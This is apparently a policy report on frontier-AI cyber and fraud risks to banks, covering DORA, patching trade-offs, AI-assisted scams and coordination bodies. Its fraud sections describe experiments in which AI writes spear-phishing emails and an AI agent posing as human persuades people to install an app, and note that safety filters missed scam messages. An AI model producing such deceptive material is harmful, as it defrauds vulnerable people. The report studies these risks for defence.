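The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the best test of whether existing rules are enough, because it is one of the most detailed sets of cyber rules for finance. The ECB told banks that DORA's requirements "remain highly relevant and valid".

After an incident, a bank has to decide whether it counts as major, using criteria such as how many customers were affected and how long the outage lasted. If it does, the bank must notify its authority within four hours of that decision and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. A fuller report is due 72 hours after the first, and a final one within a month of the second. Attackers move much faster than these deadlines, so reporting is unlikely to save the bank that was hit, though it may help the authority warn the next target.

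DORA also requires banks to test the systems behind their critical services at least once a year. Authorities select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, a harder exercise in which testers imitate a real attacker against live systems. These firms normally repeat it at least every three years, so a bank that completed one in March 2026, just before the Mythos announcement, might not face another until 2029. But the authority can demand more frequent tests without a change in the law, the kind of flexibility Crisanto and colleagues have in mind.

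Firms must mark which contracts in their registers of technology suppliers support critical services. Authorities can combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms share. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, then designate the most important suppliers as critical, and one of the three leads oversight of each. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

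DORA requires a bank to have a policy for installing patches, but also to record, test and approve every change to its systems, which can slow patching. It sets no fixed deadline for installing a patch. Each bank sets its own deadlines, and supervisors can press it to shorten them. A fixed limit of 30 days would already look too generous, so leaving the number out has helped keep DORA from becoming outdated. But without a number, it is hard to judge whether a bank that has sped up its patching is now fast enough.

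### Installing a patch now or testing it first

Some simple arithmetic shows how faster attacks change a bank's choice between installing a patch at once and testing it first.

Suppose the patch is for a computer that handles payments. Installing it untested carries a 2% chance of stopping the service for a day, which would cost £5 million. A day of automated tests reduces that chance to 0.8%, and ten days of thorough testing reduce it to 0.2%. A successful attack through the flaw would cost £50 million. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, meaning the cost of each bad outcome multiplied by its chance. All the figures are invented.

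| Chance of an attack on each day of waiting | Install untested | Test for one day | Test for ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | £100,000 | £41,000 | £20,000 |
| 0.04% | £100,000 | £60,000 | £210,000 |
| 0.04%, with temporary protection that stops nine attacks in ten | £100,000 | £42,000 | £30,000 |

A thorough ten-day test is the cheapest choice when attackers are slow, but by far the most expensive when an attack becomes twenty times as likely. One day of testing is then the cheapest. Installing the patch untested is the best choice only if the daily risk rises above 0.12%, which is three times that higher level. For most systems, faster attacks are therefore a reason to shorten testing, and a reason to skip it only in extreme cases.

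The last row shows why OSFI recommends temporary protection when a bank cannot patch immediately. The bank might disconnect the computer from the internet or allow only a few staff to reach it. If that stops most attacks, the bank can again take the full ten days to patch. Such protection also has drawbacks that the table does not include, since a payment computer is of little use if nobody can reach it.

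The calculation also treats each patch separately, but banks now expect far more patches, which makes testing both more valuable and harder to do. If a bank installs 100 untested patches, each with a 2% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is about 87%. Testing each patch for ten days lowers that to 18%, but only if the bank has enough staff to test all of them properly.

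An outage at a payment operator also hurts thousands of firms that had no say in the decision. An operator that counts those firms' losses should test more carefully than the table suggests. But a break-in at an operator would also do more damage, which gives it more reason to hurry.

The supervisors know about this conflict. OSFI warns that frequent patching can itself cause outages, and ASIC tells firms to consider how they would test and approve patches every day. The British authorities want firms to make repairs faster while limiting "the operational risks from doing so". The ECB gives the most practical advice, which is to deal first with equipment at the edge of the network and internet-facing systems, have a quick procedure for emergency changes, and write patching duties into supplier contracts.

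None of the six notices specifies how much downtime a supervisor would accept from a bank that patched in a hurry. If supervisors punish outages but overlook the flaws that banks fixed in time, managers will learn to delay patches. The Institute of International Finance, a trade body for financial firms, wants supervisors to treat planned downtime as a sign of responsible security, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Banks would obviously benefit from such leniency, but the argument is good, because customers would probably prefer a payment app that closes for an hour on Sunday night to one that fails without warning on payday.

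### Whether the existing rules reach far enough

Crisanto and colleagues write that authorities "do not have to start from a blank page", because international standards already cover most of what a bank should do before, during and after an attack. In their view, the priority is to apply those standards more urgently. Their conclusion differs from that of the ESRB, which sees no "fully effective" framework for containing the danger, though they do not criticise it by name.

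The two positions differ less than they seem to. "Fully effective" is a very high standard that lending rules don't meet either, since banks still fail. Crisanto and colleagues admit that authorities have gaps to close and need more expertise. The ESRB also welcomed the ECB's letter, which relies on DORA, so it evidently thinks the existing rules are worth enforcing.

The ESRB and Crisanto and colleagues differ more over whose behaviour has to change. A bank's supervisor can make the bank patch faster, but the ESRB thinks an effective response also needs AI companies, software companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source code. A bank supervisor has little or no power over most of them. Crisanto and colleagues also worry about suppliers that many banks share, and recommend mapping these suppliers better, running joint tests with them and making realistic plans for leaving them. Such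 plans help only if a bank can switch to another supplier, which may not be possible for services from the largest cloud companies.

The December calls for quick action on big technology companies, which Clancy reported, are aimed at this part of the problem. The ECB's timetable helps explain the impatience. Its letter came three months after the Mythos announcement, banks had almost four more months to submit plans, and carrying them out will take longer still. Model developers released several new systems in that time.

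DORA does give regulators some ways to press the suppliers. The authority overseeing a critical supplier can demand documents, inspect its premises and make recommendations, including on how it rolls out patches. If the supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the authority can impose a penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

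No such penalty applies to a supplier that cooperates but ignores the recommendation. The authority can make the refusal public, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. A bank that runs its payments on one company's cloud could not obey such an order quickly without causing an outage. The supplier knows this, so the threat of an order is probably weaker than it looks.

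A newer EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies directly to companies that sell software and connected devices. As adopted in 2024, it requires them from 11 September 2026 to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. From December 2027 they must also fix vulnerabilities without delay for as long as they support a product. The Act covers every industry and was not a response to frontier AI. It will do more to speed up suppliers than another letter to banks would, but its main duties start more than a year after the critics asked for quick action.

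## The view that fraud against customers is the larger harm

Many police forces, consumer groups and banks think that criminals do more damage by tricking customers into sending money than by breaking into computer systems, and that AI is making this fraud cheaper and more convincing. Faster patching does not protect customers from it. INTERPOL (2026) warned in March of "the industrialization of fraud". At a summit it held that month with the United Nations, a British minister called fraud "one of the defining security issues of our age", according to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*.

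The British consumer organisation Which? says that advances in AI have made scams "more sophisticated than ever", and blames Meta and other technology companies for letting fraudsters use their platforms. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, makes a similar complaint about the platforms in its yearly count of losses, the *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

The best evidence for this view is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on about a million complaints from the public. People reported losing $17.7 billion in 2025 to fraud that used the internet or other technology, which was 85% of all reported losses. The FBI lists five other crimes as cyber threats, including data breaches and ransomware (software that locks victims' files until they pay). Together they cost $518 million, so fraud cost 34 times as much.

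That ratio is probably too high, because the ransomware figure leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some firms report no loss. But even if cyber threats cost ten times the reported amount, fraud would still cost over three times as much as they do.

Yearly losses are also a poor measure of the risk that worries the ESRB, a rare attack that disrupts the whole system. To match $17.7 billion a year, an attack that came once every twenty years would have to cost about $350 billion. However, much of the fraud might have happened without AI. Complaints that mention AI account for only $893 million, and an $18 billion attack every twenty years would match that. Whether fraud is the larger AI-related harm therefore depends heavily on AI's share of it, which nobody has measured well.

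### Authorised payments, stolen accounts and false identities

In authorised push payment fraud, the victim sends the payment. In an account takeover, the criminal gets into the victim's account and sends the payment. With a false identity, the criminal opens a new account in the name of another person or someone who does not exist. UK Finance's figures for 2025 show how much the losses differ.

| Type of fraud in the UK | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
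|---|---|---|
| Authorised push payment fraud | £576.4 million | Up 19% |
| Unauthorised transfers by online, mobile or telephone banking | £104.4 million | Down 27% |
| Takeover of card accounts | £37.8 million | Down 10% |
| Card accounts opened in someone else's name | £16.1 million | Down 17% |

Total losses were £1.28 billion, and most of the remainder came from stolen cards and card details. Some of these losses also involved deception, as criminals often trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send to their phones. They then use the codes to shop online or to load the victim's card onto another phone. UK Finance classes these payments as unauthorised because the criminal made them, so the £576.4 million figure for authorised payments understates how much criminals get by deceiving people.

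The last row of the table probably understates the importance of false identities too. A criminal may open a bank account with forged documents solely to receive money stolen from other people. The statistics then record the loss under the fraud that brought the money in.

### How AI changes each stage of a fraud

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to work there. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends a stranger online over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day.

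Fraudsters start by choosing a victim. Workers in the compounds ask new contacts about their job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. AI can do some of this research before the first message by reading people's public posts and picking out details to mention.

AI then helps with the writing. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they pasted rough drafts into ChatGPT and asked for a particular style, such as an upper-class professional's. They also used it to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian, so they could target people whose language they did not speak. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

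Imitating a face or a voice helps criminals convince victims who want proof. The compounds routinely use face-swapping software for short video calls. Criminals also clone voices from recordings, for example to call a grandparent while posing as a grandchild who urgently needs money. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. According to the FBI, victims reported losing just over $5 million to these distress calls in 2025, a small amount given the publicity the calls receive.

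AI probably saves criminals the most labor in long conversations with victims. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues studied, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust. Workers now paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT and ask for a reply, and some compounds were trying out systems that let one worker talk to several victims at once. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that AI has removed the limit on how many victims a gang can handle.

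The insiders described a slower change. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI models, and nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff always took over when it was time to get the money. INTERPOL says AI agents can plan and carry out a whole fraud campaign. Both may be right, since gangs may not yet find it worthwhile to use AI for everything it can do. The interviews also ended in 2025, and models have improved since.

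Criminals can also use AI to pass identity checks. Many banks let people open an account by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. AI can fake both, and some criminals feed a fabricated video into the banking app in place of the camera feed. FinCEN, the US agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, warned in November 2024 that reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023, particularly those involving forged identity documents. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks, describe the same methods in a foreword to UK Finance's report.

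There is less evidence that AI helps criminals recruit money mules. Some mules think they have found a job, and others are helping someone they believe loves them, so the tools that write fake job adverts and romantic messages should also work for recruiting mules. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say reports of mule activity rose by 16%, but do not show that AI caused the increase.

### The Arup fraud and a later case in Singapore

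In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam but was reassured by a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, worth a total of HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

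Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the videos in advance from public footage, and the fake colleagues hardly interacted with the employee. Arup said nobody had broken into its systems. Companies had often treated a video call as a good check on a suspicious email, but this fraud succeeded because of the call.

A similar case in Singapore in March 2025 ended better. According to the Singapore police, a scammer posing as a multinational's chief financial officer contacted one of its finance directors on WhatsApp and arranged a Zoom call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The director sent US$499,000 but became suspicious when the callers asked for another US$1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money within days.

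Cases like these seem to be rare. UK Finance recorded only 197 cases in 2025 in which a criminal posed as a company's chief executive or another senior manager, with or without AI. They cost £5.6 million, less than half the previous year's total. Arup alone lost more than three times as much, although its loss would not appear in the British figures because the payments left from Hong Kong. A few frauds that large could therefore greatly change the yearly total.

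### Experiments with AI-written messages

Experiments can measure how well AI deceives people without identifying which real scams used it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for one particular person. The researchers divided 101 people into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in an email.

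Among people who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% both for emails that human experts wrote after researching each person and for emails that AI researched and wrote alone. When a person helped the AI, it was 56%. With about 25 people in each group, the last three results are effectively the same. AI did no better than the experts, but it could do the work for thousands of people at little extra cost.

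Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, followed this with a test on 108 older volunteers in California. Each received one to three AI-written emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said a real scam had recently almost cost him money, but his bank had declined the payment. The emails were templates, such as an offer of free coffee, and were not based on research into each person. That may explain why the click rate was so much lower than 54%, but the volunteers were also different and there was no comparison group. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

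*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had AI write phishing emails using people's public social media data. One group of participants rated these emails, and another rated existing phishing emails. The AI emails scored higher for realism, 4.17 against 3.77. Participants were also less suspicious of the AI emails that seemed more personal.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compared four levels of personalisation in AI-written messages, using 1,436 ratings. The most personalised messages were rated 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised on a scale of 0 to 100, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases, but this does not show how often they would actually have clicked. Because AI wrote every message, the study also cannot show whether messages written by people would have been less effective.

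The most costly scams can take months, far longer than it takes to read an email, so Gressel and colleagues tested longer relationships. For a week, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI agent. The agent made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) did so for the AI, compared with 18% (roughly four) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

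The result is striking, but the study was small, and ten other participants dropped out. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some participants may simply have preferred one app to the other. Real scammers already use ChatGPT to write replies, and the study does not show whether an agent working alone would beat a scammer who uses it.

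### Why AI's share of the losses is hard to measure

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 such complaints, which made up about 2% of all complaints and accounted for 4% of the losses.

| Type of fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | All losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
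| Business email compromise (posing as a manager or supplier) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as a government official | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

These shares could be too low, because a victim who never suspected AI would not mention it. They could also be too high, because someone who lost money on a fake trading platform that promised profits from AI might well mention AI in the complaint, even if the criminals never used it.

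The FBI thinks its figures for AI-linked fraud are too low. Victims lost more than $8 billion to investment fraud but linked only $632 million of it to AI, and the FBI concludes that many do not realise how far AI may be involved. It may be right, but the gap could also exist because most of the scams did not use AI. The FBI first published this count for 2025, so there is no trend yet.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints, partly because AI-related complaints are more often about investment fraud, where losses are large anyway. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 for those that mentioned AI and $119,000 overall, a difference of 22%. AI may not have caused even this smaller difference.

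Other widely quoted figures are less well supported. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation assumes that the true cost of online crime is about seven times what people report to the FBI, and $6.3 billion is about seven times $893 million. Many frauds do go unreported, but multiplying does not correct errors in the $893 million figure. INTERPOL says that underreporting also makes global fraud losses hard to estimate, and calls a total of $442 billion only "one estimate", according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*.

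INTERPOL is less cautious, saying that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. It probably took this ratio from Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. Chainalysis found that scams with payment links to AI suppliers took in $3.2 million each, against $719,000 for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. These figures are revenue, not profit. Investment Executive reports that the company looked for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, and gangs that were already large and well organised may be more likely to buy such tools.

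The Next Web adds that the AI-linked operations received about nine times as many transfers a day, and concludes that they reached more people and persuaded a larger share of them. The figures support the first claim but not the second, because nobody knows how many people the gangs contacted without success. If the operations lasted equally long, nine times the transfers and 4.5 times the money would also mean that each transfer was worth half as much on average.

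UK Finance counts each defrauded account or card as a case, so one person can appear several times, and it records losses before any refunds. It does not count AI use. Its data come from banks, which can see a payment but usually not how the criminal wrote the messages that led to it. AI companies can see a request to translate a friendly message, for example, but not the payment. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three common safety filters, which flagged none of them, probably because the messages looked harmless.

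Better records alone would not settle the question. If every worker in a scam compound uses ChatGPT to polish messages, every fraud from that compound involves AI, but many would have succeeded without it. Policymakers need to know how much more money criminals steal because they have AI. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar gangs with and without AI, or measure how a gang's takings change when it loses access.

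### Fraud was rising before generative AI

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Losses then doubled to $20.9 billion over the next three years, a slower rate of about 27% a year. The average yearly increase in dollars was slightly larger after 2022, at $3.5 billion compared with about $3 billion before. Neither comparison shows a sudden jump when generative AI arrived, but the pandemic had pushed people online in the earlier period, and growth might have slowed even more without AI.

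The British figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is driving fraud. Authorised push payment losses peaked at £583.2 million in 2021 and were slightly lower in 2025, even before allowing for inflation. British and American criminals can use much the same AI tools, so AI alone cannot explain why reported American losses tripled over the same period.

The types of fraud that deepfakes should help most have also not grown in Britain. UK Finance groups together scams in which a criminal diverts money that the victim meant to pay to someone genuine, such as a solicitor or their own bank. Losses from these scams fell from £284 million in 2021 to £139 million in 2025. UK Finance thinks that public campaigns and warnings during payment helped.

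The growth has been in scams where the victim knowingly pays a stranger for something that turns out to be false, such as an investment, a purchase or a relationship. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. AI could well have contributed, since these scams depend on adverts and conversation, and the compounds use ChatGPT for both. But UK Finance records a loss only when a bank confirms the fraud, so the 2025 figure includes some investment and romance scams that started years earlier.

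Banks put much of the blame on social media and telephone networks. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised push payment cases in 2025 began online and 17% through telecommunications. Online cases tend to be small and made up only 32% of losses, while telecommunications cases made up 28%. Banks could not identify the origin of another 24% of losses, up from 4% in 2022, so these shares are becoming less reliable. Banks have an interest in this argument, since they have to refund many victims and want technology companies to share the cost.

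Instant payments help criminals too. About 80% of the money lost to authorised push payment fraud in 2025 went through Faster Payments, Britain's instant payment system. The system helps explain why this kind of fraud is so common. It doesn't explain why losses rose by 19% last year, because it has existed since 2008 and already accounted for 83% of losses in 2020.

Open banking lets customers pay from their bank account through another company's app. British firms that handle these payments told Open Banking (2026) that fraud was becoming more sophisticated "rather than changing fundamentally". Their feedback was anecdotal, but it fits what the scam workers told Gressel and colleagues about using AI to do familiar work.

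AI could still have a large effect. A scam needs a way to reach the victim, a convincing story and an account to receive the money, and AI mainly reduces the cost of telling the story. A gang that is short of mule accounts will gain little from this. But if it is short of people to talk to victims, as the size of the compounds' workforce suggests, AI could let it defraud many more people, especially once AI models cost less than forced labour.

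## The view that finance should help coordinate the response to AI risk

A single bank can do little about a scam compound that spreads stolen money across dozens of other banks, or about a flaw in software it did not write. Some officials and bankers therefore want the financial industry to help organise a shared defence, and think it could start sooner than other industries because it already has much of what it would need.

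Supervisors can make a bank answer questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI technology, whether AI agents worked on their cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Banks also report serious incidents to their authorities, practise responding to cyberattacks together and can delay a suspicious payment. Central banks have cooperated across borders through the Bank for International Settlements since 1930. The largest banks can afford to try new defences early. JPMorgan Chase, for example, was among the first companies to use Claude Mythos Preview.

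Some proposals would give finance a say in how AI companies release their models. Crisanto and colleagues note that Andrew Bailey called in July for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before release. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that the operators of important financial infrastructure take part in such tests. A payment operator could then learn what a new model can do to its systems before criminals have it.

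### Why banks search too little on their own

The economic case for coordination is that firms search too little when others share the benefit, as Aldasoro and colleagues argue.

Suppose 100 banks use the same open-source component. Searching its code thoroughly would cost $2 million, and fixing the flaws would save each bank $50,000 in expected losses. A bank that paid for the whole search itself would be $1.95 million worse off, so no bank does it. Yet together the banks would save $5 million, $3 million more than the search costs.

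Sharing the cost solves the problem only if enough banks join.

| Banks that share the cost | Cost to each | Net gain to each bank that pays | Gain to each bank that does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | $30,000 | – |
| 50 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 40 | $50,000 | Nothing | $50,000 |
| 20 | $100,000 | A loss of $50,000 | $50,000 |

Each bank gains most if the others pay for the search and it doesn't. If all the others contribute, a bank that drops out raises its own gain from $30,000 to $50,000 and barely changes anyone else's share of the cost. But if more than 60 banks drop out, the rest lose money by paying for the search themselves. A supervisor could prevent this by requiring every bank to contribute, or by funding the search from the fees that many supervisors already charge.

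Real banks differ in size, and large ones need a coordinator mainly to avoid duplicating work. A very large bank that expects to save $3 million will search for flaws on its own, and the other 99 will benefit without paying. But if ten such banks search separately, they spend $20 million to find largely the same flaws, and the volunteers who maintain the component receive up to ten reports of each one.

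Banks need separate encouragement to disclose flaws. A bank that has found a flaw can often protect itself by changing its own copy of the software or restricting access to it. It gains little by telling anyone else, and may even lose by doing so. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that banks reporting flaws to a new US government clearing house could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. If a bank in the example values that risk at only $10,000, it has a reason to stay silent, even though its silence costs the other 99 banks almost $5 million. Aldasoro and colleagues say that information-sharing arrangements may need better legal protection and more reciprocity between members.

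The example assumes that everyone knows how much a search will save. In practice, a bank learns this only afterwards, if at all, because it cannot observe the attacks that a patch prevented. This makes it harder to persuade banks to pay and to tell later whether a coordinating body was worth the money.

### What the coordinating bodies do

Finance has many such bodies. The table separates what some of them have announced from what they had produced, according to reports published between July and September 2026.

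| Body | What it announced | What it had produced |
|---|---|---|
| G7 finance ministers and their Cyber Expert Group | More information-sharing, and a map of the cyber risks from AI models | A statement on AI and cyber security in 2025 |
| Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), UK | Joint work on keeping critical services running | Voluntary guidance on frontier AI and a webinar |
| Singapore's public-private task force | Exchange of defensive uses of AI, and guidance for banks | No results reported |
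| Hong Kong's Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks | Faster exchange of information about threats | No results reported |
| Japan's public-private working group | A common understanding of the threat | A request to firms for short-term measures, from two of the authorities involved |
| Gold Eagle, US | Checking and ranking of software flaws, and help with patches | Had begun to take in reports, but gave no figures |
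| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, US | Plans for crises that hit several industries at once | No results from its approaches to companies about AI |

Most of the achievements in the last column are documents. Good guidance can help a bank, but it is hard to show that it stopped any particular attack. The task forces in Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan were only months old, and a group that privately warned a bank in time might have good reasons not to disclose it.

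The G7 Cyber Expert Group is the least involved in day-to-day defence. Its 2025 statement encourages authorities to talk to AI developers, technology firms and academics. The G7's finance ministers went a little further in May 2026, when they pledged to improve the financial sector's preparedness.

Industry threat-sharing centres, called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) in the US, are more practical. The financial one, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999. When one member detects an attack, it can describe the attacker's methods to the others, who then look for the same signs in their own systems. Members can do this without agreeing on AI policy, but someone has to notice the attack first, so sharing helps less against a flaw that nobody has used yet.

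A Bank of England official and a UK Finance executive jointly chair CMORG, which brings together government and industry. It aims to include at least eight banks, plus four market infrastructures and two insurers. The Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre are also members, so banks can hear from their supervisors and from people who study attackers in the same meeting. Crisanto and colleagues report that CMORG, in its June 2026 guidance, expects the time banks have to repair a flaw to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours.

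### The Gold Eagle clearing house

The United States has tried a more ambitious approach, with an executive order of 2 June 2026 that called for a clearing house to collect reports of software flaws, check them and help get them patched. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the order makes up the clearing house of six officials, including the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Treasury manages it.

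Reports are meant to enter through VINCE, an existing system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. AI software there analyses the reports and puts the most urgent first. The reports then go to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts can contact the developer and arrange a patch before the flaw becomes public. The clearing house is also supposed to stop different organisations from scanning the same code, as in the example of the ten large banks.

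The security specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the clearinghouse could do much about vulnerability scanning, because participation is voluntary and researchers around the world will go on searching whatever they like. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's work. She also warned that the coordination centre had too few analysts for a programme this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months, which would defeat the purpose when attackers can write an exploit in minutes.

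They thought help with patches would be more valuable. The government knows which flaws foreign spies and criminal gangs are likely to use, so it can tell developers what to fix first and tell power companies or banks what to do in the meantime. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived on average seven days after exploits. A clearing house that shortened that gap by even a few days would be useful to every bank running the affected software.

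It would also gather unpatched flaws in one place. Moussouris called this a "juicy target" for hackers, who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand software projects. Banks deciding whether to report a flaw must weigh both that danger and the legal one. In July the government had not said how it would keep companies' submissions confidential, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, a former government security chief said that getting companies to take part could be one of the biggest difficulties.

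Gold Eagle is also only one of several places to report a flaw. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the software security company Chainguard have each launched their own coordination project, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists state schemes as well as federal and private ones. If a bank has to choose among half a dozen coordinators, or report to all of them, some of the duplication returns.

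Moussouris advised the government to record a baseline now, so that people can later judge whether the clearing house helped. The number of reports it receives would be a poor measure, since AI makes reports easy to produce. Better measures would be how long it takes for a patch for a serious flaw to be released and how long banks then take to install it, compared with similar flaws that did not pass through Gold Eagle.

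### Jamie Dimon and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has promoted the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a company-run group. JPMorgan, Mastercard and seven companies from insurance, energy and telecommunications launched it in February 2026. It grew out of an older working group of financial, energy and telecommunications companies, whose members had become worried about cuts to the government's cyber programmes, according to Utility Dive.

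The Alliance planned about 18 months of work. It wants to map how industries depend on each other, agree on who makes decisions in an emergency that affects several of them, help the government counter foreign attackers and advise policymakers on laws. In past exercises, the companies learned that a plan for a hurricane in one region was not much use when several emergencies happened at once. The Alliance's chairman, Ben Flatgard, leads cybersecurity policy at JPMorgan.

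AI became a larger part of its work that summer. Beginning in July, Dimon and the Alliance contacted more than 40 companies, including large banks, regional lenders, airlines and water companies, seeking a shared understanding of how they use AI and what safeguards they need. Calls from the head of the largest American bank will get other chief executives' attention, which officials often struggle to do, but the Alliance had disclosed no results by August, according to a Retail Banker International article based on a Reuters report.

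### Who gets the strongest defensive models

The members of these bodies can search for flaws only as well as their tools allow. Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which it launched with the model on 7 April 2026. The partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 50 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Those with access included the New York Stock Exchange and SWIFT. Repairing a flaw at SWIFT protects far more institutions than those given access.

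Glasswing has produced more results than the financial task forces. By late May, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. Cloudflare, which helps run and protect a large share of the world's websites, found about 2,000 bugs, around 400 of them that serious. But Anthropic had also said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found remained unpatched. Finding flaws had become easier than fixing them, which strengthens the case for coordinators who concentrate on patches.

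OpenAI gives more people access but checks who they are. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, its models refuse fewer requests from verified security staff for help with defensive work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone on 23 April and in May offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It intended the special version to refuse fewer security tasks, but not to be much more capable than the public one.

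Organisations outside Glasswing were less far behind than the secrecy around Mythos Preview suggested. In the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded slightly more often than Mythos Preview (71.4% against 68.6%), and anyone could buy it 16 days after Glasswing began. Mythos Preview was better at turning known flaws into working exploits. In another test, it succeeded 157 times and GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times. The public version of GPT-5.5 might also refuse some requests that defenders need to make. A European bank without special access was therefore at a disadvantage, but in April it could still start using GPT-5.5 to search its own code for flaws.

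### The export directive of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing members, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive because it feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic switched off both models for foreign users.

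Americans seem to have lost access too. The ESRB wrote that Anthropic had to suspend the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Crisanto and colleagues mention only foreign users, but they also report that the US Commerce Secretary later allowed 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5, which would have been unnecessary if they had kept access. The government lifted the control on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the particular weakness, and foreign customers could use both models again.

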